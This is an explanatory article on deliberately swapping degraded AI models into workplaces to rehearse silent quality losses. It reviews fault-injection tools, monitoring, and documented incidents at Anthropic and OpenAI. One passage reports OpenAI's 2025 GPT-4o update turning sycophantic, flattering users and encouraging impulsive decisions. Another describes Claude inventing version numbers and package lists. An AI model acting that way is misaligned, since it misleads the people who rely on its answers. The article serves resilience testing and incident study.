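# Using deliberately degraded AI models to rehearse a silent loss of quality

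## What a degraded stand-in is and what an exercise uses it for

A degraded stand-in is a deliberately worse AI model that the organisers of an exercise substitute for the usual one without telling its users. They use it to rehearse a failure in which a language model that many teams depend on starts giving worse answers while the service stays up. The idea comes from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of one's own computer systems to find out whether the rest keeps working. Netflix popularised the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random. A game day is a scheduled exercise of this kind, in which staff use their real incident procedures to respond to a failure that colleagues have staged.

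Suppose an insurer's claims office has sixty handlers and an AI assistant that reads each letter, finds the policy clause that applies and drafts a reply. In a normal week, 2 drafts in 100 contain a serious mistake. Then the provider changes something and the figure rises to 8, though the drafts still arrive in seconds and read well. A handler who checks twenty drafts a day and recognises every mistake used to have a 6% chance of finding two or more in a day, and now has a 48% chance. On about half her days she still sees one mistake or none, as she did on most days before the change. If every handler checks twenty drafts, the office's daily total has risen from about 24 mistakes to about 96, which would be obvious if anybody were counting.

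An outage drill does little to prepare the office for a silent loss of quality. In an outage, every handler gets an error message within the same few minutes, and the drill covers what comes next: the backup provider, the manual procedure and the call to the supplier. When quality drops silently, nobody yet knows there is anything to respond to. Gaikwad's *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, contrasts such incidents with the failure of a network path. Answer quality falls by degrees, and a raised error rate shows only across many answers, whereas a path is either up or down and one lost packet can reveal that it is dead. The degraded service returns a success code with every reply, so an observer outside the service has to detect the problem. Somebody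 also has to judge whether there is a fault at all, since a jump in refusals may be the intended effect of a new policy. Early complaints about Anthropic's Claude models looked like ordinary variation both in 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

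### Terms

A shared model is an AI model that many teams or organisations depend on at once, usually through a provider's service. The reference model is the shared model in its normal state, and organisers compare the stand-in with it. The stand-in may be a different model or the same model in a worse configuration.

A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change to the model, its serving software or its instructions. Drift is a loss of quality that occurs when the world or the inputs change while the model stays the same. For example, the insurer rewrites its policies in June, and the assistant keeps applying the old clauses. A stand-in imitates a regression directly. To rehearse drift, organisers would leave the model alone and change the documents or the questions. People in the field use these terms loosely. Conflict's *Chaos Engineering for AI Systems*, a software company's blog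 post about its own testing tool, uses "prompt drift" for prompts that work less well after a provider updates its model, which is a regression by the definitions above.

The simplest stand-in is a smaller or older model, but there are also ways to make the same model worse. Quantization stores the numbers that make up a model with fewer bits, and the rounding can reduce accuracy. A model with 70 billion of these numbers takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies mostly use it to improve a model at some task, but examples that contain deliberate mistakes can teach the model to make them. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A provider that lowers the default can cause a regression without changing the model itself.

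### What the exercise tests

An exercise can test the automatic monitoring, staff judgement, or the process that leads from a first suspicion to a decision to stop using the model. Organisers need to decide early which of these to test, because a stand-in that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

A stand-in needs the least realism when it is used to test monitoring software, because the software tracks indicators such as the share of requests that the model refuses or the share of answers that the supplied documents do not support. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines a fault by the indicator it shifts, the size of the shift and its course over time (all at once, gradually, or on and off). Faults that produce the same shift count as equivalent, whatever their causes. The companion draft, *Benchmarking Methodology for Output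 Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), accepts any mechanism that moves the indicator by the stated amount at the stated time. Testers must measure the shift they actually achieved, discard the trial if it misses the target by more than a tenth, and run at least twenty trials for each combination of fault, size, time course and load. They must also count false alarms, because making a monitor more sensitive can speed up detection but also trigger more false alarms.

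These are drafts by a single independent author, not recognized standards, but the reasoning holds up. Production records contain no trace of the faults that a monitor missed, so measuring the fraction it catches requires faults of known number and timing. Two stand-ins with the same true error rate may not be equivalent tests for every monitor, though. Some monitors use a second language model to grade the answers, and that grader may catch crude errors more easily than subtle ones.

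The kind of error matters a great deal when people are being tested, because they read answers rather than indicators. Staff in the claims office would probably notice within a morning if a stand-in turned 8 drafts in 100 into gibberish, but if it cited the neighbouring clause in 8 drafts in 100, they might miss it for weeks. A test of judgement therefore needs the right sort of errors on the right tasks. The stand-in must also be free of giveaways, meaning differences unrelated to the failure, such as speed or tone, by which people could recognise it. The setting has to be realistic too, because a handler who knows she is being tested will read more carefully. This conflicts with a rule in Gaikwad's drafts, which forbid such tests on live traffic because real users would receive wrong or unsafe answers. The rule matters little for tests of software, but in tests of staff it removes the everyday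 conditions that the organisers wanted to learn about.

The process can also fail between suspicion and decision, and Gaikwad's draft on incidents names the steps involved. Detection happens when a monitor produces a signal, and notification happens when the information reaches a responsible person. An alarm in a channel that nobody reads is detection without notification, while a user's complaint notifies someone of a problem that no monitor detected. The next steps are routing (the matter reaches the team that will deal with it), confirmation (somebody concludes that the loss is real) and mitigation (somebody reduces the harm, for instance by going back to an earlier model version). Gaikwad also counts the hops, meaning the number of parties that responsibility passes through. In the claims office, a handler might tell her team leader, who files a ticket with the IT desk, where a technician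 sees that the service is up and closes the ticket.

For this test, the errors need not be many or especially subtle, but they have to hold up when people investigate them. Somebody will type the question in again, and somebody else will ring a colleague at another branch. If only one branch has the stand-in, the colleague will get correct answers, which will suggest a local cause such as the first branch's settings. A real loss of quality in a shared model would often affect both branches. The people involved also need to have their real powers and face the real consequences of using them. Switching off an assistant is much harder when sixty people will have to draft letters by hand that afternoon than it is in a simulation.

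### Existing ways of injecting faults

Engineers already have many programs for breaking AI systems on purpose. Most target agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and call other software, known as tools, along the way. These programs differ from a model swap in where they introduce the fault.

The most common place to inject a fault is the tool call. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, wraps each call in a program that lets it through or, with a set probability, returns a fault: a timeout, a refusal for too many requests, half a response, data in a changed format, or stale data. Of 47 such faults, the simpler of two agent designs recovered from 38. It could often recover because a timeout is visible and the agent can try again. A weaker model produces no comparable error to prompt a retry. Faults that look like valid data come closer to a silent loss of quality.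 tianpan.co's *The Fault You Never Inject* (2026), an engineer's essay from May, argues that almost nobody tests for a tool that replies promptly and in the right format but with a wrong value. That was probably too strong even then, given Gupta's stale data, and by October *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) offered software that replaces words in a tool's response. Both kinds of fault originate outside the model, which itself works normally.

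AgentChaos, which Gou Tan and colleagues published in 2026, puts the fault in the model's own replies, altering them between the provider and the agent without changing the agent's code. Its 65 settings cover errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled characters and wrong formats, singly and in combination. Its most relevant finding for silent failure is that crashes did less harm than quieter faults, because the agents noticed crashes and retried. Truncation did the most damage, and diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time. The AgentChaos package page ranks "value" faults (garbled text and wrong formats) as the most dangerous in practice, but garbled text did the least damage in its own results. A human reader would notice both a garbled reply and one that stops a third of the way through, so the faults that agents miss are a poor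 guide to those a claims handler would miss. A few of the combined settings are closer to plausible mistakes, such as outdated values in the requests that the model sends to its tools.

Research benchmarks often exclude a worse model by design. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, built AgentChaosBench from 275 recorded runs of five agent systems with ten types of fault. They ran every agent on the same small model with randomness switched off, so that any difference between a healthy run and a faulty one would come from the injected fault. This suits their purpose, but it excludes the one fault that a stand-in supplies, which is a worse model. Their result is still a warning about monitoring, because the best diagnostic model they tried named the right fault type in 24.8% of cases. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies disturbed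 messages between agents and also leaves out errors that arise in a model's own reasoning. About a fifth of the failures that could be fully traced came without any immediate signal, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, inject faults at the call to the model, but only delays, rate limits, timeouts, network errors and malformed replies. The injector in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) disturbs the model's computation itself while it runs, to study how errors spread inside the model.

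Official advice has a similar gap. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for people who build agents, recommends fault experiments at least monthly and game days every quarter. The faults it lists are throttling, failed machines and broken network links, although its title could also cover a model that gives worse answers. AWS wants every scenario to have written criteria in advance for which fallback should start, how much loss is acceptable and how long recovery may take. That practice carries over to a silent loss of quality, but the organisers would need to add who should notice the loss and how soon.

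The model swap itself appears mainly in practitioners' writing. Conflict lists it among the experiments that its Firedrill tool supports, though a vendor's account of its own product is weak evidence that the method works. tianpan.co's *Game Days for Agents* (2026) makes a better case for it, recommending "degraded-model drills" in which organisers silently route an agent to a weaker or older model and watch who notices, and how. The drill covers both a planned switch to a backup model during provider trouble and an unannounced loss of quality after an update. The essay warns most about a drop in quality that doesn't show on the dashboard. It also advises against running several kinds of drill at once, because nobody can then tell which gap caused which mistake.

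### Swapping the model or planting wrong answers

Organisers who want users to encounter wrong answers can either swap in a degraded model or write the wrong answers beforehand and have a program insert them when a matching question arrives. These methods produce quite different exercises, though Conflict mentions both in a single sentence as if they were interchangeable.

Planting errors lets the organisers decide exactly how many there will be, who receives them, when, and how serious they are, and confine them to matters where a mistake does no lasting harm. Software of the AgentChaos type keeps both the model's original reply and the altered version that the recipient saw, so the organisers finish the day with a complete list of errors to score against and then correct. A swap produces no such list: if the claims office sends 200 requests to a stand-in with an 8% error rate, about 16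 of the drafts will be wrong, and somebody has to grade all 200 to find out which. Running the reference model on the same requests helps to narrow the search, but two drafts can differ without either being wrong, and both models can make the same mistake. The number and seriousness of the errors will also vary from one run to the next.

Planted answers work poorly when a user follows up on them. If a handler doubts the clause in her draft and asks the assistant whether it is sure, the healthy model answers and may well correct the error at once. If she rephrases the question in a new conversation, her wording may not match the planted answer, and she gets the right clause. Organisers can prepare only for the follow-ups they think of. A degraded model swapped in for the healthy one can answer any question, and it can go on being wrong through a whole conversation, build later steps on an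 early mistake, or defend the mistake when challenged. It may also back down, as the real shared model might after a regression. A test of judgement is meant in large part to find out what happens to a user's doubt during such an exchange.

A middle course is to have a second model rewrite the healthy model's replies in transit, adding an error to some of them. This works for unforeseen questions and keeps a record of both versions. But the healthy model still sees the conversation, so the second model has to keep rewriting through every later turn to make the error last, and its style may reveal the rewriting.

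Planted or rewritten answers are usually better for testing monitoring, because the size of the fault has to be exact and the trial has to be repeatable. They can also work for testing staff who only do single look-ups. The case for swapping in a degraded model is much stronger when people converse with the assistant or an agent takes many steps with its output. It is also much stronger when the exercise tests the chain of decisions, because the people investigating will ask questions the organisers didn't foresee. The two methods also combine well. Organisers can use a degraded model for most answers and plant a few known errors among them, so that they can time exactly when at least some mistakes are discovered.

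## What real losses of quality have looked like

Organisers of a rehearsal need a real failure to copy, whether they swap in a worse model or plant wrong answers. The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which explained several losses of quality after their users had complained. This sample is skewed because a fault that nobody complained about would rarely lead to a published explanation, so the typical silent loss may be smaller or odder than the ones below. However, the companies could compare the complaints with their own records of what had changed and when, which outsiders cannot do.

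### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company started investigating only in late August, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

The earliest fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some short requests to servers Anthropic had set up for very long prompts. An unofficial summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), puts the share at 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, then the company's mid-sized model, rising to 16% in the worst hour. The share rose after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread traffic across its servers. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the worst period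 from that day to 4 September, when the fix went out.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server, though the share of requests misrouted was far lower for most of the month. Stickiness matters a great deal for anyone copying this fault. Suppose the insurer's sixty claims handlers each check twenty drafts a day and 16% of all drafts come from faulty servers. If routing is random, every handler gets about three of those drafts a day. If it is perfectly sticky, about ten handlers get only drafts from faulty servers and the other fifty get none, so a worried handler who asks the person at the next desk will probably hear that everything is fine.

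The second fault, a misconfiguration introduced on 25 August, caused some servers to occasionally give a high probability to words that did not belong. An English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. InfoQ reports that the corruption lasted until 28 August for the larger Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. This was the easiest of the three faults for a reader to recognise, at least when the output contained the wrong script.

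The third was a compiler error. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, keeps a short list of the most likely ones and picks one. Working out the exact list takes time, so on Google's TPU chips Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return the wrong list. The most probable token could then drop out, according to Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software. If a claims assistant was about to write "clause 14" and "14" was missing from the list, it would write some other number in an otherwise normal sentence.

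This bug was also inconsistent. It depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. A workaround from the previous December had hidden the problem until late August. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. A stand-in that gets the same question wrong every time would be a poor copy of this fault, because a handler who asked again would often have got the right answer and blamed the first wrong answer on chance.

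*Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about the postmortem, highlights the company's reasons for not finding the faults sooner. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. That is plausible for any test that scores only the final answer, since a model can make a mistake partway through, correct it and still pass, while a user who reads every line sees the mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

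Even after the investigation began, public information about the faults was incomplete. On 9 September the incident page listed two resolved faults and an open inquiry into Opus 4.1. Three days later Anthropic added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. According to FAUN.dev's timeline, the compiler error ended on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3. The routing fix reached customers of Google's Vertex AI on 16 September and those of Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September, a day after Anthropic had closed the incident. So two organisations using the same model through different clouds could have had different failures, and an IT desk that relied on the incident page could have declared the problem fixed too early.

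### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the next well-documented case, in April 2026, Anthropic traced about a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model, not to a fault in the model or the servers running it. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model directly. An insurer whose assistant used the API would have had normal service while its own programmers struggled with Claude Code.

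On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days after the change.

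A dialog in the product had explained this change, but one user did not know about it until the output "nosedived", and estimated losing perhaps a day's work. The user was replying to bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, on the forum Hacker News. A loss can be silent for users even when the provider has announced its cause. It is also hard to give a time to discovery here, because users noticed quickly and Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed, but Anthropic took five weeks to judge that the trade-off was a bad one.

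The second change introduced a bug, and is more interesting to imitate. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a cost-saving measure that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. The model kept working, but with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

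The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. The hour's pause probably explains much of this, since a test that runs without a break would never trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, a change to how the software displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April, fifteen days after release. Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the surrounding files to Opus 4.7, which found the bug, and to Opus 4.6, which did not.

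Each time the software deleted reasoning, the stored copy of the conversation no longer matched, so the service had to process more text afresh. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. A team that tracked its usage might have noticed a problem before a team that only read the output.

On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a brevity instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression. While investigating the older complaints, its engineers then removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on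 one evaluation with the brevity instruction than without it. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Four days was quick, but the discovery owed a lot to luck, because engineers were already looking for something else. The 3% figure comes from one evaluation out of a broad set and doesn't measure coding work in general. The timing would also have made the loss harder for users to recognise, because people who have just received a new model expect it to behave differently.

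Because the three changes started on different dates and affected different sessions, together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Between 26 March and 7 April, one programmer could have been using a model with both lower effort and missing reasoning, while a colleague who had set effort to high and never left a session idle had neither problem.

### What one user's logs can establish

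*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions posted on GitHub, is the best-known outside evidence on this period. Claude itself wrote the report, using one developer's records from 30 January to 1 April. Its most useful measure, the number of files the model read for each file it edited, fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 after 8 March. Over the same interval, the share of edits to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the developer's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

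These numbers come from behaviour, so anyone with session logs could compute them without grading answers. They are much weaker as evidence of when the decline began or what caused it. Weekly reads per edit fell from 21.8 in late January to 6.3 a week later, so the steepest fall happened during what the report calls the good period. The ratio was down to 2.8 by mid-February and stayed between 1.6 and 3.2 for the rest of the record, with no obvious step when Anthropic lowered the effort setting in March. The workload also changed, which may have affected the ratio because different work needs different amounts of reading. The developer went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in March.

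Another figure in the report is almost useless as evidence. A filter that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" went off 173 times in the seventeen days after 8 March and never before then. The developer wrote the filter in response to this behaviour, adding each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier count was almost bound to be low.

The report attributed the decline to reduced reasoning and tied it closely to an update that hid the reasoning from users. bcherny replied that the update changed only the display, but acknowledged two other changes that would have contributed to the reduced reasoning: a switch on 9 February to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, and the lower effort setting in early March. The report had estimated that the typical block of reasoning shrank by about two-thirds by late February, so only the switch came early enough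 to explain that fall.

In a separate comment, bcherny described transcripts from a user whose requests had all asked for high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number or a list of software packages, and it had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. The team was still investigating, and Anthropic did not include adaptive thinking among the three causes it published later that month. It may have been a fourth contributor, or it may have mattered only for some users. Either way, the pattern is worth copying in a rehearsal, with good and bad answers alternating within one conversation while the effort setting the user sees stays on high.

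### Losses from training, routing and drift

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong in training and made the model sycophantic, though its output was in one sense more attractive than before. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

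The model did well on the standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear. Engineers changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

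Satisfaction ratings were misleading here, which makes this kind of loss awkward to rehearse. A claims assistant that agreed with every handler's first guess would produce more wrong decisions and perhaps fewer complaints. Organisers who copy this kind of loss can't rely on complaints alone to measure whether people noticed, and it would help to include someone whose job is to disagree with the assistant.

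The closest confirmed case to a model swap came with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a router, a program that chose a faster or a more thorough model for each question. According to Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Choosing between models was part of the product, so this wasn't quite a case of a provider serving a different model from the one requested, but a user with a hard question would have had much the same experience.

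Some losses are very short. The web article *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that on 15 May 2026 the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, acknowledged that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and the next day announced a complete fix. An office that reviews its error figures once a week could miss such an episode.

The cases above were all regressions, but there is also a documented case of drift from medicine. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson and colleagues described a sepsis-warning model at the University of Michigan's hospital that began to raise spurious alarms in the spring of 2020. The model had learned from patients in whom fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 brought in many patients with fever from another cause, and the hospital switched the model off in April. Going back to an earlier version fixed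 most of the regressions above, but it would not have helped here because the earlier version had learned from the same kind of patients. Drift that caused a model to miss cases would have been harder to notice, since it would not have produced spurious alarms.

### Complaints without a confirmed fault

Complaints exposed most of these failures, but users also complain about declines that no provider has confirmed. Within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, praise gave way to complaints that the model had become less intelligent. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, collected reports that Chinese-speaking users were affected most and that the service was sending many of them to weaker models. Some users found that an app update on 15 September helped a little. The article suggests that a shortage of computing power or deliberate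 limits may be to blame, but it quotes no confirmation from OpenAI, so this remains a reported decline with an unknown cause.

The same article links to a web page that tries to identify the model behind an answer. The page sets three challenges involving random numbers, on the theory that each model has a recognisable style of making them up. Whether or not the page is reliable, some users evidently check which model they have been given, and organisers who secretly substitute one should expect that.

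People can complain even when nothing is wrong with a model, because they have moved on to harder tasks, remember the failures, or preferred the old model. Complaints at the launch of GPT-5 had both kinds of cause. The router had failed, but many Reddit users also argued that GPT-4o had served them better, and a working router might not have changed their minds.

Users can correctly notice a decline but be wrong about its cause. A popular theory in 2026 was that Claude got worse during American business hours, when demand was high. benvanik's report found slightly less reasoning outside working hours after 8 March, the opposite of what the theory predicted, but still suggested that the service was rationing reasoning according to load. Anthropic denied in 2025 that it ever reduced quality because of demand, and in 2026 it denied intentionally degrading its models.

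Organisers of an exercise therefore need to know how many people complain in a normal week. If four of the sixty claims handlers usually complain about the assistant, four complaints during the exercise don't show that anyone has noticed the stand-in. It would help to record what each person complained about and whether the assistant's answer was wrong.

### Writing the failure profile

Organisers can turn cases like these into failure profiles, which are written descriptions of what the stand-in has to reproduce. The table gives profiles for two of the faults Anthropic confirmed.

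| Feature | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, 2025 | Brevity instruction in Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | No published figure | 3% on one evaluation; nothing on the tests before release |
| Tasks hit | Short requests that went to servers meant for long ones | Coding |
| Share of traffic | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Claude Code on three models; no direct API traffic |
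| Same users affected throughout? | Often, because follow-ups tended to reach the same server | Yes, for as long as they used the product with those models |
| Onset | Small on 5 August, then a sharp rise from 29 August | All at once on 16 April, alongside a new model |
| Duration | 30 days until the main fix; about two weeks longer on some clouds | 4 days |
| Visible signs | Worse answers in some conversations and normal ones in others; no error message | Shorter messages, as intended, and weaker code |

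The size of the loss is the hardest figure to establish, and probably the one that matters most for a test of staff judgement. Anthropic published how many requests went to the wrong servers but not how much worse the resulting answers were. Organisers who copy that fault can take the timing, the share of traffic and the stickiness of the routing from the record, but they will have to choose the error rate themselves. It seems better to run the exercise at two or three plausible rates than to pick one and treat it as the historical value.

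## Swapping in a smaller or an older model

Once organisers have a failure profile, the quickest way to simulate it is to let an existing weaker model answer some of the requests. To do that they need a gateway, a program that passes requests from the staff's software to the provider. If staff type directly into the provider's own app, the organisers have nowhere to make the switch.

### Routing requests to the stand-in

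A gateway can give the staff's software a single model name and choose which model answers each request. *Virtual models*, a page in the manual for the gateway program agentgateway, explains how to set this up. The organisers register the reference model and the stand-in as internal targets, which users cannot call directly, then publish one name for both and give each a weight that sets its share of requests. The manual's example sends 90% of requests to GPT-4o and 10% to the smaller GPT-4o mini. The log records both the name the software asked for and the model the gateway chose, so the organisers can tell afterwards which answers came from the stand-in. The log would not show a switch like this during a real regression at the provider, so the organisers also have to hide it from the people they are testing. They can end the exercise with one change to the routing rule, and Cloudflare's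 *Dynamic routing* describes a gateway that can roll back such changes instantly.

In partial substitution, organisers send only some of the requests to the stand-in, which lets them set the average loss. If the reference model is right on 90% of tasks and the stand-in on 70%, sending the stand-in a quarter of the requests gives an average accuracy of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%. The loss equals the stand-in's share multiplied by the gap between the two models, so organisers can calculate the share needed for a given loss. To raise the claims office's bad drafts from 2 in 100 to 8 in 100, they would send the stand-in a third of the requests if it gets 20 in 100 wrong, or three quarters if it gets 10 in 100 wrong.

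This calculation holds only if the gateway picks requests at random. Organisers can instead route requests by branch or by type of letter, but then the loss depends on how the two models compare on those particular letters.

Organisers also have to decide whether the gateway picks a model at random for each message or for each conversation. If every message has a one-in-four chance of going to the stand-in, only 10% of eight-message conversations avoid it entirely, compared with 75% if the gateway picks once per conversation. Picking once per conversation is closer to Anthropic's sticky misrouting of 2025. According to Databricks' *Configure routing and fallbacks for model services*, its gateway automatically keeps each session on one model if the user's software sends a header identifying the session. Keeping sessions on one model makes the actual share less predictable, though. If each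 of the sixty handlers keeps one session open all day, a 25% setting could easily put anywhere from 8 to 22 of them on the stand-in, so organisers should check the real split in the usage log.

When both models answer within one conversation, the reference model may do worse than usual after a few bad replies from the stand-in, which the averaging formula doesn't account for. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's earlier answers and found that it then made more errors of its own. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect.

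Traffic volume limits how soon anyone can notice a swap. *Chaos Engineering for AI Systems* (2025), a guide on the website Thread Transfer, suggests replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and expects an alert within five minutes. The claims office produces 1,200 drafts in an eight-hour day, or about a dozen every five minutes. At 8 errors in 100, only about one of those dozen would be wrong, which no monitor could reliably distinguish from a normal five minutes.

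### The smaller sibling

Providers usually sell a model family in several sizes, and a smaller model from the same family is the most convenient stand-in. How much worse it is depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives scores for three sizes and for the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded the GPT-5.6 family.

| Test (scores in %) | Sol (largest) | Terra | Luna (smallest) | GPT-5.5 |
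|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: hard science questions | 94.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering tasks | 64.6 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0: operating a computer | 62.6 | 50.2 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | 83.0 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| MRCR v2: recall from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text | 91.5 | 89.6 | 41.3 | 81.5 |

Luna trails Sol by about two points on science questions and software engineering, which nobody would notice in daily use, but by fifty on recall from very long texts. A claims office that feeds its assistant one letter at a time might never see the difference, while one that loads a complete file of several hundred pages would see the assistant miss things constantly. Terra loses a lot on computer use and almost nothing on long recall, so it isn't a halfway point between the two. Organisers therefore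 have to measure each candidate on their own kind of work, because they can't reliably predict the error rate they will get from a general ranking.

Small losses per step add up on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 98%, about 34. A handler who reads one step sees almost no difference between the two models, though the weaker one can complete tasks only about half as long with the same chance of success.

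Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, so the p^t formula overestimates success. *LUMINA* (2026) found a similar gap in simulated environments with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). In some settings, the models completed almost no tasks even though more than 60% of their individual steps were correct.

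Smaller models also recall fewer rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results automatically. In the Llama family, 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter model were fully correct, against 63% at 70 billion and 30% at 8 billion. The works that the 8-billion model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the largest model, so the small model mostly recalled famous works. Some of the errors gave a real paper the wrong year or journal, which suits a rehearsal well. Very small models are much less suitable. One listed the same book repeatedly with different dates, which any reader would spot.

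A smaller model mostly loses knowledge of obscure facts, which few people check. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models trained on identical text and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed on rare ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models of known size 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This matters less than it seems for the claims assistant, because the assistant reads the policy clause from a document. A smaller model from the same family would more likely go wrong when a handler asks about an obscure court ruling that isn't in the file.

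A model's missing knowledge goes unnoticed only if the model guesses instead of declining to answer. Li found that when Google's smaller Gemma models lacked a rare fact, they gave a wrong answer 89–97% of the time, whereas the small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3–4% of the time and otherwise declined. If a stand-in keeps declining, people will quickly complain about the refusals, which are a different failure from the one in most profiles.

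### The older version

An older version of the shared model can be as large as the current one and still perform much worse. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 64.6% on a benchmark of scientific workflows, up from 22.4%. An older flagship and a smaller sibling also have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than Luna on SWE-Bench Pro but almost twice as good at long recall. Li found no sign that newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size, so an older version may store as many facts as its successor, except about recent events.

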